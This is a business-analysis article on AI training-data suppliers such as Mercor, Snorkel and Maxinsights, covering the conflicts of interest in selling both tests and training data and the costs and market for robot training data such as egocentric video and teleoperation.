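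The purchase also gives Mercor a way to earn money if labs come to rely less on human feedback. Some researchers think that practice in environments could replace it for certain tasks, according to 茄子, while Mercor maintains that fields such as law will still need experts. But Foody had personally invested in Deeptune before Mercor bought it, and so stood to gain from a higher price. Dina raised this as a possible conflict of interest.

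### Selling both the training and the test

A more general conflict of interest arises when a firm sells training data and runs the test that shows whether a model needs it. Mercor's APEX series includes tests of long office tasks, accounting and software engineering, and its website lists Mercor's off-the-shelf training data under the same heading. Scale and Surge also publish tests and sell data.

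Such a firm gains when a model scores badly, because a low score creates demand for training. It gains again if the score rises afterwards, because the customer concludes that the data worked. The firm can produce both results by choosing which tasks to include, without falsifying anything.

Suppose 80% of a company's cases are routine and 20% are difficult. Its model gets 90% of the routine cases right and 40% of the difficult ones, so in real use it is right 80% of the time. A labelling firm writes a test in which half the cases are difficult, and the model scores 65%. The company then buys training that raises the model's accuracy on difficult cases from 40% to 60%. The test score rises from 65% to 75%, but accuracy in real use rises only from 80% to 84%.

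A test with many difficult cases shows more about where a model fails than a test full of routine ones. The company can correct the result by weighting each kind of case according to how often it occurs. A harder problem is that people at the same firm may know what is in the test when they write the training tasks. The model then learns the habits of the firm's writers, such as hiding a trap in a footnote, and does better on their test than on other tests.

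The labs have some protection, because they keep private tests and can run ablations. An ordinary company may have neither, and Foody describes Mercor's custom tests as a way to find out where more training could help. Mercor also sells data for that training, so it has a financial interest in the results. Its tests may be honest and competent, but a customer would be wise to get a second opinion before buying the data.

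The company could get one by keeping a set of cases the training firm never sees. Mohamed recommends agreeing the rubrics with the customer before anyone starts improving the system, and keeping the test in a form a regulator can run independently. Both would reduce the problem. A company could also hire one firm to write the test and another to supply the data, though it would lose the convenience of a single supplier and might have to explain its business twice.

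### Snorkel's move in the opposite direction

While Mercor and Scale try to become less dependent on selling data, Snorkel has moved from selling software to selling data. It grew out of research at Stanford University on how to label large datasets without having people read every item. For example, a bank that wanted to find complaints among its emails could write rules, such as one that marks any email containing "refund" as a complaint. Each rule makes mistakes, so the software estimates how reliable each one is from how the rules agree and disagree, then combines their results.

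In the simplest version, a rule that is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). A rule that is right 90% of the time has a weight of about 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of about 0.4, so the first rule outweighs two of the weaker ones combined. Snorkel sold companies software for doing this with their own data. It was not a frontier lab's supplier, and its customers could use the same tool on many projects. Labelling firms now hope for roughly the same kind of business.

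Snorkel's data business turned out to be far larger than its software business. The company's annualized revenue reportedly rose from about $20 million to over $350 million after the change. Some of the increase may be money that passes through to experts, as it does at Mercor, but gross profit would still have grown. At a typical software margin of 80%, the software business produced about $16 million of gross profit a year. The data business would produce about $116 million at Mercor's margin of 33%, and $70 million at a margin of 20%.

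Most of the money still seems to come from AI developers. Meta placed $150 million of orders with Surge in 2024, more than seven times Snorkel's former annual revenue, and a software company would need many ordinary customers to match that. Companies also had to learn to use Snorkel's tools and supply their own staff, whereas a lab can order finished data.

Foody could reasonably reply that Snorkel tried to sell to companies too early, before open models were good enough to be worth training. Snorkel's experience doesn't prove that Mercor's plan will fail, but it shows that a product isn't enough if few customers will pay much for it. Snorkel may also have kept more of its old business than the change suggests, since a firm can use its own software to make data more cheaply and keep the savings as profit.

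### When a supplier competes with its customers

If a bank follows Foody's advice and trains its own version of an open model, it will probably buy less from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which are among Mercor's largest customers. The labs are also moving towards Scale's new business. Anthropic's enterprise AI venture has bought a consultancy, according to a headline above The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*.

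If a labelling firm helps companies replace a lab's models, the lab could switch to a supplier that doesn't. Suppose Mercor lost a lab that provides 20% of its revenue for this reason, while its revenue from companies doubled from 9% to 18% of the present total. If all the work earned a gross margin of 33%, Mercor would lose gross profit equal to 6.6% of its present revenue and gain only 3%. If the work for companies earned 59%, as Mercor's 2027 forecast seems to require, the gain would be 5.3%, still less than the loss.

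The labs may not react so strongly. They put up with suppliers that also work for their direct competitors, and a lab that needs good data before a training run has more urgent concerns than a few banks using open models. The threat would be more serious if Mercor sold a finished model or agent under its own name. Training a model that belongs to the customer is easier to defend, because Mercor can say it is selling the same service to someone new, but it also means Mercor gives up much of what makes a product valuable.

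Ownership is a smaller concern for Mercor than it was for Scale. Mercor helps Nvidia, a customer, develop its own open models, and Nvidia invested in Mercor's November round. But at least 13 investors shared a stake of less than 4% in that round, whereas Meta bought 49% of Scale. Buteau wrote after the Meta deal that "neutrality is now part of the product", and Mercor has so far stayed mostly neutral.

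Mercor will now have to convince companies of its neutrality as well. Foody's claim that each side of the business improves the other might appeal to a lab that wants to know what work is valuable inside companies. But a bank might ask whether the methods it shows Mercor will end up in a model that its competitors can use. Mercor could promise to keep the two sides apart, but stricter separation would reduce what each can learn from the other.

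Scale has less to lose by competing with the labs because many of them have already stopped or reduced their orders. Mercor can best afford to build a separate business when its revenue from labs is highest, so doing it then could put the most revenue at risk.

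## Robot data: specialist sellers and robot makers that collect their own

Robotics developers, who are short of training data, are another possible market for labelling firms. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate that the existing stock of good, accessible text is 300 trillion tokens. For robots, someone has to record most of the examples on purpose, which is the kind of work labelling firms organise. But any company that can hand out cameras can do some of this recording, and several robot makers and a large retailer now collect their own data.

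### Four ways to record a task

Suppose a developer wants a robot to put a cup under a coffee grinder. An operator does the task with the robot by remote control, and the recording contains the camera images and the position of each of the robot's joints. During training, the model receives one moment of the recording and predicts the next movement, and the training algorithm reduces the difference between that prediction and what the operator did. The robot can make every recorded movement, but the operator often can't feel the cup. Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

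A person can use a handheld capture device to record training data without a robot. They pick up a cup, for example, with a gripper like a robot's, usually with a camera attached, and the device records the gripper's path. It doesn't record how the robot's joints should move, so the robot may be unable to follow the same path.

With egocentric video, the person uses their own hands, and software estimates how the camera and fingers moved. People can record while doing their normal jobs, so this is the easiest method to expand. But the camera doesn't measure force or touch. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) gives the example of a seamstress who feels whether the cloth is straight and adjusts her grip. A robot could watch her work for thousands of hours and still be unable to sew a garment. The robot's hands may also have fewer fingers than hers, or none.

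Simulation replaces the physical task with a computer model of it. NVIDIA generated 750,000 simulated robot movements in 11 hours, which it says is equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. The simulator can record every force, but it calculates those forces from its own physics model. Cables, cloth and friction are hard to model, so a movement that works in simulation may fail on a real robot.

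| Method | What it records | Reported Chinese price | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Images and the robot's own movements | 500–1,000 yuan an hour ($74–$147) | Usually touch, and a wide variety of places |
| Handheld device | Images and the gripper's path | 100–300 yuan an hour ($15–$44) | The arm's joint movements, and usually touch |
| Egocentric video | The scene and, after processing, estimated hand movements | 100–300 yuan an hour | Force, touch and a match to the robot's body |
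| Simulation | Everything in the simulated scene | – | Fully realistic physics |

The prices come from 易's enquiries, which group handheld devices with egocentric video. These prices may be low by international standards, since Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* says teleoperation often costs hundreds of dollars an hour.

### Does video of people help robots?

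The best-known evidence comes from *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia project that first trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video. Software estimated the position of 21 points on each hand and converted them into movements for a robotic hand with 22 movable joints. The model learned to predict those movements. Most of the estimates were rough, but 829 hours of the video came from *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset recorded with Apple headsets that track each finger joint.

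Next, people and a robot performed the same 344 types of tabletop task in front of matching cameras. The recordings, about 50 hours of humans and 4 hours of the robot, taught the model how human movements correspond to the robot's. Finally, Zheng and colleagues trained the model on five test tasks, such as rolling up a shirt and moving liquid with a syringe. They used 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each task except the shirt, which needed only 20.

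The finished system's average success rate was 54% above that of a baseline without the pretraining. The system also used the matched recordings, so the gain doesn't come from video alone. Separate runs skipped the matched stage and changed only the amount of video. In those runs, average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. This is strong evidence that more video helps, although every version learned the test tasks from robot demonstrations.

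The matched recordings mattered most when robot data was scarce. With one robot demonstration and 100 matching human ones, the full system folded a shirt successfully 88% of the time. Versions that lacked either the video or the matched stage failed, so the result depended on four hours of robot recordings as well as more than 20,000 hours of video.

Zheng and colleagues also fitted a formula for the model's error in predicting hand movements, L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D). Each doubling of the video reduces the error by about 0.002. They define D as the number of hours of video, but it is presumably in thousands of hours, because the formula would otherwise give a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible.

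The researchers found no diminishing returns in the sense that each doubling of the data kept reducing error, but each doubling costs a buyer twice as much as the last. At 200 yuan an hour, going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours costs 2 million yuan, while going from 1 million to 2 million hours costs 200 million yuan for the same reduction in error. The formula also predicts zero error at roughly 3 million hours, so the trend has to flatten before then, though that figure is very approximate because the coefficients are rounded. gmagazine reports that the robot company Dyna has since trained on more than a million hours and found its own scaling law.

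GR00T 2, which Nvidia introduced in November, learns to predict both the robot's next movement and what the camera will see next, so it can learn from video that has no robot commands. According to 虎嗅's *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026), Nvidia trained it on about 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 hours from handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. In a controlled comparison, adding all the human video raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%.

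*Practice Makes Precise*, Nvidia's own account (Docca, 2026), covers another test with 50 tasks. Without any demonstrations of these tasks, GR00T 2 completed 40 of them at least once, but its average success rate was only 40%, according to 虎嗅. The average rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and to 95% with five, which take less than three minutes to record.

These results support the optimists' view that developers will want a lot of human video, but few companies may need to pay for it. Nvidia has published 100,000 hours of its footage and plans to release the GR00T 2 model in December. A small robot maker could then start from that model and record a few minutes for each new task, without buying general footage. The large orders would come from the few companies that train such models from scratch, so sellers could end up depending on a small number of customers, as sellers of language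 data do.

Orders are also still small. At the Chinese prices above, all the human and robot recordings used to train GR00T 2 would cost about $8 million to $22 million, which is at most about a fifth of what Mercor billed in an average month in the first half of 2026.

Developers may also need less robot data if general models learn to control robots. 虎嗅 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, a test of robot tasks, but took 18.56 seconds to decide on each action. The fast version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.124 seconds per action. A robot that waits 18 seconds can't catch a slipping cup, so specialised models still have a clear advantage in quick or delicate work.

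None of these tests shows that a robot can cope in any home or workplace it is put in. In a Rest of World story carried by Scroll, Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, called the idea that video and teleoperation will achieve this "very unproven".

### What an hour costs to make

People earn little for filming their work. A seamstress 易 describes gets an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera on the job, and Scroll describes a woman in her 50s who earns 20 yuan an hour for filming her chores. 易 tried one platform that pays a basic rate of 20 yuan per accepted hour, plus a daily bonus for people who record enough. It accepted a little over 20 minutes of a 30-minute recording and paid less than 10 yuan. Renting the camera costs at least 19 yuan a day, so one accepted hour at the basic rate would barely cover the rental.

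Preparing the footage costs much more than capturing it. Workers or software have to cut the video into separate actions, describe them, estimate the hand movements and check the results. An unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). The table combines these costs with 易's prices.

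| Case | Capture | Preparation | Total cost | Price per sale | Sales needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost, high price | 100 yuan | 500 yuan | 600 yuan | 300 yuan | 2 |
| Middle | 100 yuan | 600 yuan | 700 yuan | 200 yuan | 4 |
| High cost, low price | 100 yuan | 700 yuan | 800 yuan | 100 yuan | 8 |
| Unprepared footage | 100 yuan | – | 100 yuan | 200 yuan | 1 |

In the middle case, three sales bring in 600 yuan and leave the firm 100 yuan short. A fourth sale gives it a profit of 100 yuan, before any spending on offices or sales staff.

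The costs and prices come from different sources and may describe different products. The expert may have meant footage with detailed hand tracking, while 易's prices may include video with little processing. If so, the last row is closer to the truth and a firm can make money from a single sale. At least some firms seem to cover their costs. One that 易 visited said it broke even in 2025, though it also sells equipment and software.

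Yuan Rizheng founded EgoScale, a Chinese data company that shares its name with an Nvidia project. In 雷峰网's *对话 EgoScale 创始人*, he says he thinks at most five Chinese firms, including his own, make money from egocentric data. He says 80% of his collectors' footage is usable, compared with 50% or even 10% elsewhere. If capture costs 100 yuan per recorded hour, a usable hour costs 125 yuan at his rate, 200 yuan at 50% and 1,000 yuan at 10%. Yuan has a reason to make competitors look bad, but rejected footage could ruin a firm that pays its collectors for every hour they record.

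Teleoperation may be no more profitable, despite its higher price. *What a robot hour actually costs* estimates the labour cost of one usable hour at 265 to 2,244 yuan, using disclosures from the company that runs what it calls China's largest such facility. The range is wide because nobody outside the company knows how many usable hours a robot and its operator produce in a day. At a selling price of 500 to 1,000 yuan, the business could be very profitable or lose money on every hour, before counting the cost of the robot.

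Preparing the data should become cheaper. Nvidia has released EgoHand, a free model that reconstructs hand movements in three dimensions, and Yuan says his firm runs the whole process with fewer than 20 full-time employees. But competitors can use the same free tools, so sellers may have to pass the savings on to buyers.

### Why sellers can't always sell an hour again

A robotics developer may specify the lighting, the background and the exact movements it wants. EconoTimes reports that contracts for such footage may give the buyer exclusive rights, so the seller cannot offer it to anyone else. As with other exclusive data, the price then has to cover the whole cost. In the middle case it would have to be at least 700 yuan, or 3.5 times the ordinary price. These firms may be unable to insist on that, since they have little bargaining power, according to ChinaTalk.

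Exclusivity may not give the buyer much either. Yuan says many data companies hire crews through the same labour agencies. After a crew finishes filming for one company, the agency offers the crew to a competitor, and it films the same tasks in the same place. The two companies own different recordings, but a model would learn almost the same things from both. One large customer told Yuan it had seen 40 or 50 demonstrations from suppliers, several of which looked identical.

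Where contracts allow it, Yuan's firm checks how much of its existing footage it can reuse before filming for a new project. Reuse takes work because customers want different picture shapes, resolutions and file formats, and some change their requirements after delivery. Yuan says he could list about 30 such details. Selling an hour of footage a second time may therefore cost the firm something, though much less than filming and preparing it again.

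Free footage also limits resale. Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026* reports that Build AI released about 1 million hours in April, free for commercial use. At 200 yuan an hour, that footage would have cost a buyer about $30 million. Build AI's earlier release, *Egocentric-100K*, contains 100,405 hours of factory work. Another supplier, Lightwheel, plans to publish about 90,000 hours with hand positions already marked, according to LightwheelAI's *EgoSuite-Open100K*.

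The shortage of ordinary footage is easing quickly, so sellers need to offer data that the free collections lack, such as footage from unusual workplaces, accurate finger tracking or force measurements. Zheng and colleagues found that a model trained only on wrist movements did badly at tasks that depend on the fingers, which gives developers a reason to pay for detailed tracking.

### The specialist sellers

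Specialists such as Mecka, Maxinsights and Memories.ai pay people to record everyday tasks. Maxinsights has more than 5,000 contractors in six countries. Dina (2026), in *Maxinsights*, reports that the company has recorded over 2 million hours, 1.5 million of them ready for training. Eight of its more than 30 customers have recurring contracts, which is unusual in a business that mostly sells projects.

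Maxinsights may still depend heavily on two companies for its sales. It says it supplied all 200,000 hours of egocentric video for Genesis AI's latest model and was the largest supplier for Dyna's, which used more than a million hours. Customers that need this much footage also have the most to gain from collecting their own.

Memories.ai makes a small wearable camera and says people recorded more than 1 million hours of footage in the first month of its platform's trial. It aims for more than 10 million hours by March 2027 (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). At 100 yuan an hour, the first million would have cost about $15 million, and the company has raised only $16 million in total. It must be paying much less per hour, earning a lot from customers, or counting footage it hasn't paid for.

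Both companies are adding products. Maxinsights now has software that checks footage as it arrives, and is developing a glove with Genesis that measures how hard a hand grips. Both improve its data but don't put robots to work. Memories.ai has gone further by adapting Nvidia's Cosmos models to customers' specific tasks, as well as selling footage.

The Munich company microagi is the closest to a deployment business. It records a customer's workers with cameras and sensor gloves, then trains an existing model to do a particular job in that factory (Stanciuc, 2026, *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots*). It doesn't build its own robots or models. Docca describes microagi training GR00T 2 by trial and error in simulation, then using it to swap Ethernet cables with a robotic arm.

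This could be a better business than selling hours of video, because factory managers care whether the cables are in place, not how much footage the robot needed. If better models need less data, microagi's costs fall, whereas a firm that sells video by the hour loses sales. But microagi takes on the risk that the robot won't work. The robot may also need a lot of adjustment for each factory, as with Scale's deployment work.

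XDOF specialises in robot recordings. With researchers from Berkeley, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Amazon, it released 3,553 hours of teleoperation for free, covering 195 tasks. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* that the best robot models usually depend on private data and that published descriptions leave out too much for others to repeat the work. To put researchers on an equal footing, they also published the models, the training software and the design of the inexpensive two-armed robot they used.

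XDOF may also have commercial reasons for the release. At Chinese prices the recordings would sell for only about $260,000 to $520,000, which is cheap advertising if the release wins a few large orders. Researchers who adopt the same robot will also need more data that fits it. The team had 7,000 hours for its own experiments, about twice what it released, so it probably hasn't given away all its data.

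### Robot makers and retailers that film for themselves

In August 2026, the American robot maker Figure launched Index, an app that pays people to film tasks such as cooking and tidying. Figure uses the videos to train its Helix models. By October, users in 112 countries had uploaded 37.5 million clips, according to Figure's founder, as reported by 易. If each clip lasted a minute, the total would be 625,000 hours, more than Nvidia used for GR00T 2.

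JD.com, the Chinese online retailer, plans to collect 10 million hours of video in two years from up to 600,000 people, or about 17 hours each if all of them take part. It has its own camera and can film in warehouses, shops and homes. Its employees already do the work being filmed, so the extra cost of recording them could be closer to the seamstress's 10 yuan than to the 100 yuan a specialist might spend.

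Preparing the footage may limit JD's plan more than filming it. At a total cost of 700 yuan an hour, 10 million prepared hours would cost 7 billion yuan, or about $1 billion. JD would probably have to automate most of the preparation or use only part of the footage.

It makes sense for both companies to collect their own data rather than buy it, because they need a steady supply and can recruit people to film chores fairly easily. They also don't have to sell each hour of data four times to justify collecting it. But they earn nothing from the data unless it eventually improves a robot or some other part of their business.

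The effect on specialist sellers could be severe. The brokerage Zheshang Securities expects the Chinese market for robot data to be worth 2.1 billion yuan in 2026. JD plans to produce 10 million hours of data for itself, which would be worth 2 billion yuan at 200 yuan an hour, nearly as much as that year's entire market. If JD sold any surplus, prices for ordinary footage would probably fall.

Some robot makers also sell the data they collect. The Chinese robot maker Agibot runs a Shanghai facility where operators steer robots through tasks such as folding shirts. Wency Chen of the South China Morning Post reports that Agibot trains its own models on the recordings and also sells them for up to several hundred yuan an hour. Mifeng, which grew out of Agibot, has produced more than 1 million hours of data with portable equipment and works with Tencent's robotics laboratory. A robot maker can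 sell data at prices too low for a specialist to survive on, because it would have recorded much of the data for its own use anyway.

Companies have less reason to keep videos of chores to themselves than records of their own robots at work. A competitor can pay someone else to film dishwashing, but it can't easily obtain records of how Figure's robots fail in customers' homes. Li Zhongyu, a robotics researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, suggested to 易 that companies start with video of people, put robots to work and then train on what the robots record. Driving fleets already produce training data as they operate, but few general-purpose robots have enough useful work to produce data on that scale.

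### How the market differs from language data

A robot recording fits some machines much better than others, whereas a legal exercise can train any language model. China alone had more than 140 makers of humanoid robots and more than 330 humanoid models in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Teleoperation data for one company's robot arm may need conversion before it is useful for another's, and recordings made for a robot may lose much of their value if its maker fails.

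This problem may shrink. Zheng and colleagues' video pretraining also helped a robot with a different, three-fingered hand, raising its success rates by more than 30 percentage points. Google DeepMind (2026) says its latest small robotics model can adapt to a completely new robot with a few hours of data. Such adaptability would make old recordings easier to resell, but buyers would order only a few hours of data for each new robot instead of thousands.

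The buyers are also much less established than OpenAI or Google. Fortune reports that Chinese humanoid makers received a little over 2 billion yuan of orders in 2025, many of them from state-owned enterprises, and that laboratories buy the robots for research. Chibo Tang, an investor, told Fortune that the robots' uses are "still so limited". Many robot makers depend on investors, whereas a language-model developer can pay for data with subscription revenue. If funding runs out before robots become useful, orders for data will fall, however much the data helps.

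Zheshang's forecast assumes this won't happen. Zheshang expects the Chinese market to grow to 174.1 billion yuan by 2030, about 83 times its 2026 size. 易 cautions that the forecast depends on a large rise in demand, and that no authoritative figures exist even for current sales of egocentric data.

Buyers don't yet agree on how to train with the data. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) reviews several competing methods. Some models learn to predict future video, some predict wrist movements, and others learn a compressed description of what should happen next. A developer that trains on finger movements needs hand tracking, but one that wants raw video has little reason to pay for it.

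The choice of method can matter more than the data. Allshire and colleagues trained six model designs on the same 7,000 hours of recordings and tested them on three tasks. Average progress ranged from 11.7% to 67.5%, depending on the design. A buyer using the worst design could easily have concluded that the recordings were useless. Testing is slow because it requires real robots and repeated trials, though errors in predicted movements gave a rough guide to the results.

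A seller may spend 600 yuan preparing an hour of footage for one training method, then find that its next customer wants something else. If it still has the original footage and the right to use it, it can process the video again without paying anyone to repeat the task, but if it has signed away those rights, it has to film again.
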